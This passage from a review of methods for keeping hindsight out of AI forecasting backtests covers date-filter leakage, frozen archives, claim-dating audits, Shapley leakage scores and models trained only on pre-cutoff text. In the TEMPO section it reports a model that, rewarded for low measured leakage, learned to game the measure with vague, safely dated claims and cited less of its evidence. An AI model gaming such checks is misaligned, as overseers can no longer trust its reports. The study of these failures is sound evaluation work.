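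3. Ask for a forecast from a date between the split and the launch, giving the model both sets of articles.

If every invented launch failed, the forecaster would learn that launches usually fail. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest choosing which events to include according to the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a type of launch a 60% chance of success, about 60% of those launches should succeed.

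This correction works only if the 60% is free of hindsight. Suppose the evidence in January supported 60%, but knowledge of the launch raises the model's estimate to 80%. The training set would then contain too many successes, and the forecaster would learn the bias that the invented failures were meant to remove. A market price from that time would be a safer basis where one exists.

The model that writes the fictional articles is given the planned ending, so it may include a warning sign before every failure. Such briefing-selection leakage in the training data could teach the forecaster to rely on these signs, which are rarer and less reliable in real news.

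Lee and colleagues did not test the proposal. They also suggest training on real events that models remember poorly, such as which of two research ideas performed better on a benchmark. They cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on 7,000 such pairs and reached 77% accuracy on 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff, compared with about 50% for systems without this training. This approach keeps real outcomes and evidence, but it is limited to questions that few people wrote about afterwards. It is not yet known whether the skill carries over to elections or wars.

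## Replaying prediction markets with an archive frozen in time

A language model that searches the web can read how an event ended even if it learned nothing about the event in training. The simplest safeguard, which many researchers have relied on, is to limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* and found that the search results still contained major clues for most questions. Other researchers have replaced the live web with an archive that no longer changes.

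### What a date filter lets through

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 settled questions from Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries on Google with its date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. They then repeated the searches on DuckDuckGo. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded each page from 0 to 4 for how much its information from after the question opened revealed about the answer.

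| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages checked | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The grades matched those of human annotators for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

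Later information got in by several routes. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a launch database that was first published in 2017, but its owners had kept adding entries through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

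Checking a page's own date doesn't reliably exclude later information. One page marked as last updated in 2020 included the fact that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. For a question about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, the search found a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

Old pages have had more time to change. For forecast dates in 2021 or 2022, about 46% of Google's pages contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. The filter is therefore least reliable for older questions, which researchers need for a large sample.

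### How far leaked pages improve the score

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all opened after the model's training cutoff. Each question had at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
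| Only pages revealing the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

More than 70 clean pages barely reduced the error, while about five leaked pages cut it by more than half. A researcher who trusted the date filter could easily credit that improvement to good research.

The experiment exaggerates how much leakage would affect an ordinary backtest, because every question had a page with the answer and the model read only the leaked pages. As a rough guide, if the same gain occurred on only 41% of questions, the average score would fall from 0.242 to about 0.19. That error of about 0.05 would still be large when researchers compare systems by differences of 0.01. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also reports substantial leakage from unfiltered retrieval.

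### Rebuilding the web of a past date

One alternative is to save the pages while the question is still open. FutureSearch collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question this way. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes its newer question set, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. But someone must plan the collection before the event. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), the ranking can also leak later information, because the system orders its saved pages by a live Google search.

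Another option is to clean the live web. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, had a language model remove search results and pages that contained later information or revealed the answer. On 61 questions, this lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. They rejected a simple date check because some old pages, such as Yahoo Finance's price histories, are updated with new numbers.

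However, their filter is given the correct answer, so it can delete a genuine prediction because it came true and keep one that turned out wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a case where it removed a forecast of award nominations that was published two days before the announcement. Some of the 25 to 37 points may therefore reflect lost evidence, and the remaining evidence may be biased against the actual outcome.

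A third approach uses an archive collected for other purposes. *FutureSim* relies on stored news articles because its developers found faults in search services' date filters. Ye and colleagues' Hindcast uses Reddit.

### Hindcast's archive and its date check

Ye and colleagues started from monthly copies of 20 Reddit forums, covering January 2024 to January 2026. After removing short and unpopular posts, they had 18.3 million documents, nearly all comments. A model can search the archive, open a post, read its comments or look up an author's history. Each time, the database returns only documents created before the forecast date. Because the database applies this cutoff, it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

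The frozen archive prevents the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found, since a stored post has no live sidebar and does not include later edits. The popularity filter, which drops documents with a voting score below 5, may still leak a little information. Some votes may have come after the forecast date, and readers may have favoured posts that had turned out to be right.

Ye and colleagues took their questions from 216 settled markets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Of these, 106 ended in Yes and 110 in No. The forecast date was the day before the market closed or the archive's last day, 31 January 2026, whichever came first. Nine open models forecast every market five times with the archive and five times without it.

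| Model | Brier score without archive | Brier score with archive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |

Retrieval improved the score for eight of the nine models. Ye and colleagues suspect that the exception, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote such long chains of reasoning that they crowded out the evidence.

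A better Brier score did not always mean more correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right side in 66.1% of cases without the archive and 60.0% with it. Its score still improved because its wrong forecasts moved closer to 50%.

Retrieval helped most on sports, awards and commodity prices, where Reddit users discuss concrete facts before the outcome. It did the most harm on entertainment, where nearly all the markets were about whether a particular song would reach number one that week. Most songs don't, and the models were usually right when they stayed near that low base rate, as they did without the archive. When they had the archive, they found fans' excitement about a new release and treated it as evidence that the song would reach number one.

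Moving the forecast date made little difference to accuracy. Qwen3-8B, one of two models tested, was right 61.0% of the time when a quarter of the market's life had passed and 63.4% at the end. Ye and colleagues conclude that retrieval reaches its full benefit early. These small models may instead make poor use of fresh news, since a good forecaster should usually improve as the outcome gets closer.

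The archive controls only what a model reads during the test, so the model may still know an outcome from its training data. Ye and colleagues therefore used models that predate the period their markets cover. The largest has 32 billion parameters. A fair test of a newer model needs newer markets and, eventually, newer snapshots. An archive that ends in January is already too old for Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data runs to June 2026.

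### Choosing questions with the answer in view

Ye and colleagues reintroduced some hindsight when they chose their markets. They had Qwen3-32B search the archive for evidence on each side of a market, scored how well the evidence supported the side that won, and kept only markets where that support was strong, because they wanted questions on which retrieval could make a difference. But a forecaster in January 2026 could not have known which markets had evidence favoring the eventual outcome.

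Wang and colleagues object that this favours questions the archive already answers. Suppose Reddit discussions point to the right outcome in 70 of 100 markets and the wrong one in 30. Dropping most of the 30 makes the archive look far more reliable than it was. The table therefore probably overstates the benefit of retrieval. Qwen3-32B, which judged the evidence, also had the largest relative improvement, perhaps partly because the selection favoured evidence it found convincing.

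Balancing the outcomes causes a different problem. Of the 3,427 settled markets, 83% ended in No. The final set contains 106 of the 576 Yes markets and 110 of the 2,851 No markets, so a Yes market was almost five times as likely to be included. Suppose traders correctly priced a group of markets at 17%. About half of the markets selected from that group would have ended in Yes. A forecaster who justifiably answered 17% for each would score about 0.36 on them, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

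A question set can also reveal answers if it includes only questions settled by a certain date, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth living to 100. To prevent this, Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Keeping hindsight out of the questions is hard even with a careful design. Wang and colleagues look for events that were already on calendars or in the news on the forecast date, and they set numerical thresholds from earlier data. Yet their first release includes some questions written with the outcomes visible.

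### The market price as a yardstick

As in the three-candidate election example, a forecast can score well and still be far from the contemporary probability. Researchers can use a market price from the forecast date to estimate that distance, in addition to scoring the forecast against the outcome.

The price can also help detect leakage. A single correct forecast far from the price could reflect insight, luck or a leaked result. If a model's forecasts often differ sharply from the price and are almost always right when they do, the model either forecasts better than the traders or has learned the outcomes. In a backtest, a researcher should rule out leakage before crediting the model with skill.

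Ye and colleagues include the distance from the market price in their design but report no results for it. Wang and colleagues compare models with a market, but only on how well each predicted the outcomes. They gave 54 questions linked to Polymarket, with a forecast date of 1 July 2026, to eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For the market's forecast, they used the price about a minute before that date began.

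The measure is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Without search, every model scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

Leakage probably explains little of this improvement. The models searched both an archive of 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date and live web pages that another model had screened. Unlike Chai and colleagues' filter, the screening model saw neither the question nor the answer. In runs that used only web search, it withheld 16% of the pages it reviewed. Across all 287 questions, the archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain from using both sources. Screened web search scored only about 0.9 points higher than the archive, and some of that difference came from legitimate pages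 the archive lacked.

The comparison with the market is less reliable because it covers only 54 questions and some of the prices came from markets with little trading. Among the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, the median market had a total trading volume of about $10,400. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the models gave the same probabilities as the traders.

A market price is a useful comparison only if the model has not seen it. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may find the market's forecast online and copy it. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much seeing the price helps a model without search. Its score on market questions from an existing benchmark improved from 0.116 to 0.103 when they gave it the price. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. Alur's and Wang's teams both block prediction-market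 sites. Hindcast's models read only Reddit, where a post can still quote the odds.

### A leak judged too small to matter

Alur and colleagues' system, developed at Bridgewater AIA Labs, combines several search agents, a supervisor that resolves their disagreements and a statistical correction. On a benchmark of 498 questions, it scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison is only credible if the search results did not reveal the answers.

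Alur and colleagues had a language model check 4,411 search results for information from after the forecast date. It flagged 5.35%. They then examined 502 results by hand and found that most flags were false alarms, but the model had missed 9 of 25 real leaks. Correcting for both errors, they estimated that about 1.65% of results leaked.

They also recalculated the system's score without the supervisor and the statistical correction. The score was 0.1159 with all forecasts, 0.1161 without the flagged ones, and 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags. They concluded that leakage did not materially affect performance.

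The conclusion is plausible, but the checks are weaker than they seem. The first cannot remove leaks that the checker missed, and the second does not cover questions with fewer than five flags, although a single page can reveal an answer. Even a low leak rate per result can affect many questions. If each forecast used 30 results, and each result had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, 39% of forecasts would include at least one leak. The share would be lower if leaks cluster on certain questions, as they probably do.

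The leakage rate also depends on the model that searches. When Alur and colleagues tested different models on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, gpt-oss-120b appeared to be the best, with a score of 0.1076. But 17.09% of its news queries leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the questions. Alur and colleagues called its lead a "mirage". El Lahib and colleagues used the same model, so their large drop in the Brier score may be partly due to how well the model exploits leaks.

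Better evidence comes from a live test in August 2025, when no page could contain the outcomes. On 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, while the market price scored 0.1111. Search can therefore help a great deal without leakage, but 64 markets are too few to establish that the system is better than the traders. On the 1,610 backtested questions, the market scored better than the system, at 0.111 to 0.126. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, does not accept backtests as conclusive evidence that any system equals a superforecaster, and recommends more testing in live tournaments.

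## Checking when each stated reason became public

When a forecaster gives reasons, a reader can check whether anyone could have known each one at the time. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zeyu Zhang, Ryan Chen and Bradly Stadie use this test to measure leakage and then filter it out of forecasts. Their method can catch leaks from a model's weights as well as from web pages, but only if the model writes down the leaked information.

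### Dating a claim

The forecasting model lists the facts it relies on and the date each became public. It then writes an argument that cites these facts by number and gives its forecast. An auditor, also a language model, treats each fact as a separate claim and estimates the earliest date on which the public could have known it or worked it out. If that date is later than the forecast date, the claim counts as leaked.

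The date a reason became public can differ from the date in the claim. A basketball player's scoring average for the 2018–19 season became knowable only in April 2019, when the season's statistics were final. If a date is vague, the auditor uses the latest possible date, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.

To save searches, the auditor sorts claims into nine types. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of Supreme Court justices, always pass. The outcome being forecast and its consequences always fail. The other five types, which include events and measurements, need a date check. The auditor searches the web if the model's own date is missing or implausible.

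One question, with a forecast date of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Three of the model's seven claims mentioned a settlement with the US securities regulator, which the model dated to late August. The auditor corrected the date to 29 September. It also rejected a claim that revealed the answer by stating the $20 million fine. But it wrongly labelled three dated events, including the tweet, as timeless definitions. This did no harm because all three came before the forecast date, but a later event with the same wrong label would not have been checked.

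Whether a claim passes can also depend on its wording. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) train models to avoid late evidence and use a similar audit. For a forecast dated 2 August 2021, their auditor rejected the claim that the basketball player Patty Mills was 33 during that summer's transfer period, because he did not turn 33 until 11 August. It passed another forecast's claim that he would turn 33 that month, although anyone who knew his date of birth could have made either claim.

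The auditor checks when a claim became public but not whether it is true. In the same tests, it passed one forecast's claim that Occidental Petroleum's revenue fell 14% in the third quarter of 2019 and another forecast's claim that it rose 10%.

### Measuring a claim's influence

A leaked claim matters more if it drives the forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie measure this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They hide all the claims, reveal them one at a time, and record how far each one moves the forecast. A claim's Shapley value, *φ*, is its average effect over all possible orders. Then

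leakage = sum of |*φ*| for the leaked claims ÷ sum of |*φ*| for all claims.

Suppose a model must forecast on 1 October whether a mayor will win re-election in November. It answers 80% and gives three reasons:

- A: The mayor led a September poll by four points.
- B: Unemployment in the city fell over the summer.
- C: The mayor's rival pulled out of a debate on 20 October.

Claim C has leaked. The table shows the model's forecast for each set of claims.

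| Claims shown | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 60% |
| B | 54% |
| C | 74% |
| A and B | 64% |
| A and C | 78% |
| B and C | 76% |
| All three | 80% |

Claim C adds 24 points if it comes first, 18 after only A, 22 after only B, and 16 if it comes last. It is first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its average effect is (24 + 24 + 18 + 22 + 16 + 16)/6 = 20 points. The same calculation gives 7 points for A and 3 for B. Leakage is therefore 20/30, or 67%, although C is the only one of the three claims that leaked.

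### From a measurement to a filter

The researchers built the audit into a forecasting procedure called TimeSPEC:

1. A language model writes search queries, and a search service returns pages dated before the forecast date. As El Lahib and colleagues found, such date filters let later information through.
2. The forecasting model reads the results and drafts its evidence, argument and forecast.
3. The auditor dates each claim and searches for more information if the date is uncertain.
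4. If any claim fails, the model writes a second draft without the failed claims.
5. The auditor checks the second draft and discards any claim that fails.
6. The model makes a final forecast from the approved claims of both drafts.

The fourth step gives the model the leaked facts again, because the prompt includes the first draft's evidence and identifies the items that failed. The last step uses a new prompt without the leaked facts, but they may already have influenced which old facts the model put in its second draft.

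### Results on 2,769 questions

Zhang, Chen and Stadie tested TimeSPEC on Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They compared it with three simpler methods: an instruction to use only earlier information, the same instruction with an audit but no search, and dated search without an audit.

Of the 2,769 yes-or-no questions, 1,942 came from forecasting tournaments and resolved before all three models' training cutoffs. On Qwen3.5-35B, dated search had 13.1% leakage and 85.4% accuracy, while TimeSPEC had 1.8% leakage and 83.9% accuracy. The audit removed about 86% of the measured leakage and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. These accuracy figures are consistent with two explanations: the leaked claims may have contributed little, or the model may still have used the outcomes after the claims stating them were removed.

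The other 827 questions were controls that resolved after every model's cutoff, so any real leak had to come from a web page. Controls can also be used to measure how often the auditor raises false alarms. In the *TEMPO* tests, Zhang and Stadie had two Qwen models answer 216 control questions without search, and the auditor flagged at most 0.7% of the claims on any task. False alarms therefore seem rare, but controls can't show how many real leaks the auditor misses. They also can't show whether remembering an outcome affects the final forecast, because the models have no outcome to remember.

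### What enforcement costs on three tasks

Zhang, Chen and Stadie also gave Qwen3.5-35B three tasks that differ in how much hindsight should help. It forecast 100 US court cases, estimated the yearly pay in 137 basketball contracts, and ranked the five companies in each of 100 groups by their share returns. The returns covered the six months from December 2019, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

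Each cell gives leakage, then the task score. Higher task scores are better, but each task has its own scale. For shares, a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Method | Court cases | Salaries | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 11.7%, 0.815 | 58.5%, 0.635 | 26.0%, 0.704 |
| Instruction and audit | 5.6%, 0.813 | 11.3%, 0.555 | 10.2%, 0.602 |
| Dated search | 32.5%, 0.835 | 61.7%, 0.889 | 73.3%, 0.724 |
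| TimeSPEC | 5.9%, 0.818 | 12.8%, 0.695 | 12.2%, 0.613 |

TimeSPEC performed worse than dated search by 0.017 on court cases, 0.194 on salaries and 0.111 on shares. The researchers attribute the small gap on court cases to the good evidence already available in earlier rulings and statutes. Leaks mattered more in the other two tasks. The most influential claim had leaked in 75% of salary forecasts with dated search and 15% with TimeSPEC, and in 80% and 7% of share rankings, respectively.

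The audit without search had slightly less leakage than TimeSPEC on all three tasks. Search instead helped by supplying evidence that raised the salary score from 0.555 to 0.695.

One of the researchers' examples casts doubt on their use of the loss of performance to measure how much of the original score came from contamination. A week before the basketball player Kevin Durant agreed to a contract worth $41.06 million a year, TimeSPEC forecast $29.5 million with no measured leakage. The researchers call this error honest, but the instruction-only forecast included an auditor-approved claim that the maximum salary for a player with Durant's experience was about $39.9 million. A forecaster who expected a star to get the maximum would have missed by only 3%, without any hindsight. At least part of TimeSPEC's error therefore came from missing evidence or poor reasoning.

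### How a biased forecast can score zero leakage

TimeSPEC controls which claims appear in the final prompt, but the model that reads them may still have the outcome in its weights. The researchers acknowledge that TimeSPEC does not remove such information. The only safeguard at this stage is an instruction to use only the approved evidence, and such instructions have failed in other tests.

Suppose the mayor in the earlier example won, and TimeSPEC removes claim C. A model with no memory of the result would give a probability of 50% without any claims and 64% with A and B. A model that remembers the result might give 80% without any claims and 88% with A and B. The 64% and 88% forecasts both have 0% leakage because they cite only old facts.

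The formula misses the 24-point difference because Shapley values add up to the change from the forecast with no claims to the forecast with all of them. That change excludes any effect memory had on the starting forecast. Memory can even make a written leak look less important. If the model would forecast 88% without claim C, adding C can't raise the forecast by much, so C may get a small Shapley value.

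Even when a model cites only facts that were public at the time, hindsight can influence which facts it chooses, just as it influenced reasoning that looked clean in the tests of simulated ignorance. In one group of healthcare companies, TimeSPEC had 0% leakage and still ranked Moderna first, citing its recovery in 2019. Moderna did come first, but because of its Covid vaccine. This example is weak evidence of hindsight, since a random ranking would put Moderna first one time in five.

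TimeSPEC averaged 0.613 across all 100 share rankings, which is more suspicious because the researchers chose this period for being unpredictable. But every ranking covered the same six months, so one lucky preference, such as for companies with little debt, could have improved many of them.

In a *TEMPO* example about five energy companies, TimeSPEC scored 0.90 with no measured leakage. The model wrote that it had no direct evidence about the financial performance of three of them, but ranked them anyway. It may have relied on its memory, or it may have copied the order in the question, since the paper's description of the task lists the three in the same order. The leakage figure does not show which it did.

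Training a model to lower its measured leakage can make that measurement even less informative. In an early version of *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie rewarded a model for accuracy and low leakage. Within 50 training steps, it had learned to write vague claims with safe dates, and it cited only 53% of the evidence it listed, down from 88%. They later added rewards for citing more evidence and for longer reasoning.

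### Measuring the influence of memory

The easiest extra check is to report the forecast with no claims, which the Shapley calculation already requires. If this forecast favours the actual outcomes much more strongly than market prices did on the forecast dates, memory is a likely cause, but the model may also have legitimate background knowledge that it did not write down.

A better test would give the approved claims to two models that differ only in whether they have read the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie built such a pair in their work on backtest scores. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), except that one copy's text included news-style documents with the outcomes of forecasting questions, and those outcomes were removed from the other copy's text.

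The number of these documents per question varied from 0 to 64 across 988 questions. With no documents, the copies forecast about equally well. For the copy that had read the outcomes, one document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents by 0.063.

If both copies received TimeSPEC's approved claims and one copy's forecasts were consistently closer to the outcomes, the difference would show the influence of memory. In the mayor example, the forecasts would be 88% and 64%. This comparison would still miss hindsight in the choice of claims, because both copies would read the same ones. To detect that too, each copy would have to run the whole procedure from the first search.

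Researchers can't usually retrain a commercial model, but they can compare it with another model that has an earlier cutoff. They need questions from before and after the newer model's cutoff, all of which resolved after the older model's cutoff. With Brier scores, where lower is better, the estimate is

inflation = (newer model's later score − its earlier score) − (older model's later score − its earlier score).

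Suppose the newer model scores 0.12 on the earlier questions and 0.20 on the later ones, while the older model scores 0.19 and 0.21. The gap is 0.08 for the newer model and 0.02 for the older one, so the inflation is 0.06 and the newer model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.18. If TimeSPEC's forecasts showed this much inflation with almost no measured leakage, the outcomes were probably affecting the forecasts without appearing in the written claims.

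The calculation assumes that both models benefit equally from legitimate knowledge of recent events. If the comparison model is much weaker, the model being tested can look contaminated when it isn't. For one Qwen3.5 model, Zhang and Stadie found no significant inflation when they compared it with GPT-5, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The test also misses small effects. In their comparisons with GPT-5, the smallest inflation it could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model.

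## Models trained only on text from before the event

Developers train a dated model only on text from before a chosen date, so the outcomes of later events are never in its weights. Instructions, anonymised headlines and audits of written claims don't remove an outcome the model has already learned. Owain Evans proposed several uses for dated models in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. In one, a model trained on text up to 2019 would forecast events up to 2024.

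Evans also wants to know what the model would predict as evidence of the Covid-19 outbreak accumulated, since human forecasters often made mistakes about what would come next. The model would not have to foresee the pandemic itself.

### Sharing the cost between dates

Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words of text and cost more than $200 million to train. Training a separate model for every forecast date would multiply that cost, so Evans suggests forking the training. A developer trains one model on text up to 2021 and copies it. The original then trains on the same text again, while the copy trains on text from 2022 to 2024. The original stays free of hindsight because it never trains on anything written after 2021. Evans warns that forked models might be slightly worse, since the kind of text changes partway through training.

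Date-labelled training is even cheaper. The developer marks each document with its date, trains a single model on all of them, and later asks for an answer as of, say, 2019. The labels could help the model distinguish a preview of an election from a history written three years later, but both documents would still adjust the same weights. Evans accepts that later knowledge could contaminate the answers, and presents this method as a complement to a model trained only on text from before the date. Jia found that a date in the prompt can bring out hindsight, which is another reason for caution, although Jia did not test models trained with date labels.

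Old text is also scarce. A developer could get more training data by having another model paraphrase it, but a modern model might add later knowledge. Evans's solution is to first train a weak model on the old text, then have it write the paraphrases.

### Surprise at the twentieth century

Several teams have built models trained only on text from before the Second World War. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings from before 1931. They chose that date because US copyright has expired on works published through 1930.

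Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built the smaller TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries.

Levine's and Luo's teams both checked the cutoff by measuring how much descriptions of historical events surprise the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length of the description in bytes.

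Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events were to the language model Talkie, in bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter). The descriptions came from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test on several models with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones, and TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 and 1.60. For a 100-letter description, talkie's increase adds up to 47 bits, which makes the wording more than 100 trillion times less probable. A modern Llama model showed no such rise in the 20th century.

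The rise in surprise is good evidence that the developers kept most later text out, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the formula gives the probability of a string of words, not of an event. A model from 1930 would give a low probability to a sentence about a television broadcast or a computer even if the event it described had been easy to foresee. Active History's essay *The Archive is Not a Toy* objects that the talkie announcement claims predictive ability without reproducible evidence. Luo and colleagues reproduced the rise in surprise with a different list of events, but nobody has yet turned it into a measure of forecasting skill.

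### Asking what happened next

An average over hundreds of events would barely change if a few had leaked into the training text. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked each model to explain 1,744 of the events and say when they took place. They left out any event whose description contained the year. Under a strict rule, an answer counted only if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. A relaxed rule required only the detail.

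| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff (strict, relaxed) | Events after the cutoff (strict, relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 34.5%, 53.3% | 0.0%, 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version | 1913 | 6.2%, 20.3% | 0.1%, 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6%, 13.5% | 0.0%, 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column probably understate how many later events leaked into the training text. TypewriterLM gave a correct detail for only a fifth of the events that its text should cover, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. Dividing the relaxed rates (0.6% by 20.3%) suggests that about 3% of the later events had leaked into its text. The same calculation gives 1.7% for talkie. Both estimates are rough. They may be too low because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than legitimate ones, or too high because some of the correct details may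 be lucky guesses.

The test can also miss a known leak. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws from 1933 and 1935, but it still scored zero under the strict rule. In an earlier run, it had correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

### A new model for every year

Researchers in finance need models with closely spaced training cutoffs, so that a forecast for 2015 can draw on everything up to the end of 2014. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of models with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each has roughly 1.5 billion parameters, and the underlying models were trained on 70 billion tokens.

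The researchers gave the models headlines from January 2007 to July 2023 about individual companies and asked whether each was favourable for the share price. They simulated buying the shares with favourable news and betting against those with unfavourable news, and measured the next day's return. For each headline, they used the version of ChronoGPT from the year before. The other three models were trained on text from the whole period or most of it. The table gives the Sharpe ratio for each model.

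| Model | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, previous year's version | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.38 |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.76 |

ChronoGPT's ratio is 62% of Qwen's and 54% of the larger Llama's. He et al. conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent ability to predict returns remains without leakage. A survey of trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), repeats this range as the share of the ability that is genuine.

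The paper says "at least" because ChronoGPT is also the weaker model. Qwen was trained on about 31 times as many tokens, so some of the gap reflects skill rather than hindsight. But the figures are not a firm minimum. The smallest Llama was also trained on later text and had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.38, so dividing ChronoGPT's ratio by Llama's would put the surviving share at 250%. Over sixteen and a half years, each Sharpe ratio also has a margin of error of about 0.5, which is almost as large as the gap between ChronoGPT and Qwen.

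He and colleagues offer a second argument that hindsight matters little here. If it helped much, the 2024 version should have beaten the earlier ones in every period, because its training text covered all of them, but it did not. However, a model this small may retain too little about individual companies to benefit, so the result may not apply to larger models. The result is also somewhat at odds with the *DatedGPT* tests, in which small models did predict returns better when their training text covered the outcome.

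The clearest evidence that some of the prediction is real comes from models that cannot have read any outcome. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) uses a version of ChronoGPT whose training text ends in 1999, before the first news article in the sample. Its predictions of returns were still statistically significant, though less accurate than those of models trained on later text. This shows that some of the prediction is real, but not how much. In their December 2026 survey, Engelberg, He and colleagues treat the size of the bias as a question to settle separately for each application, using benchmarks free of the bias.

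### How later text still gets in

Later information can leak into a model trained on text from before a cutoff if some of its documents are misdated. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to Harvard's catalogue, which gives a book's year of printing but may date a journal or series by its first volume. The model could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, probably because its text included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An early version also had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which the catalogue dates to 1789.

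Books can also contain footnotes and commentary that editors added long after the text was written. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* gives the example of a book from 1925 with a preface added in 1960. Levine and colleagues used a classifier, a program that sorts documents, to catch such additions, but facts about the Second World War and the United Nations still got through.

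Luo and colleagues instead wrote rules to delete web addresses, library stamps and publishers' details. These additions matter less for a forecast than leaked information about a later war, but they show how much modern handling adds to old text. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produces "Digitized by Google".

Later knowledge can also enter a model when it is taught to hold a conversation. Developers normally do this with thousands of example questions and answers, many of them written by modern models. Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts when they trained talkie. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* reports that their sources included letter-writing manuals. But they then refined talkie's answers with reinforcement learning, using another language model to judge which answers were better. Luo and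 colleagues argue that feedback from a modern model inevitably brings in modern language and behaviour.

TypewriterLM follows a much stricter rule. Its example answers may contain only words from a passage printed before 1914, plus a short list of common words such as "the", and any number must also appear in the passage. A version of TypewriterLM then wrote most of the questions, producing 287,860 question-answer pairs. However, Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions, and modern models helped to select the best pairs. These models could have favoured passages that seem important today, much as Ghosh's simulated briefings favoured technologies that later succeeded.

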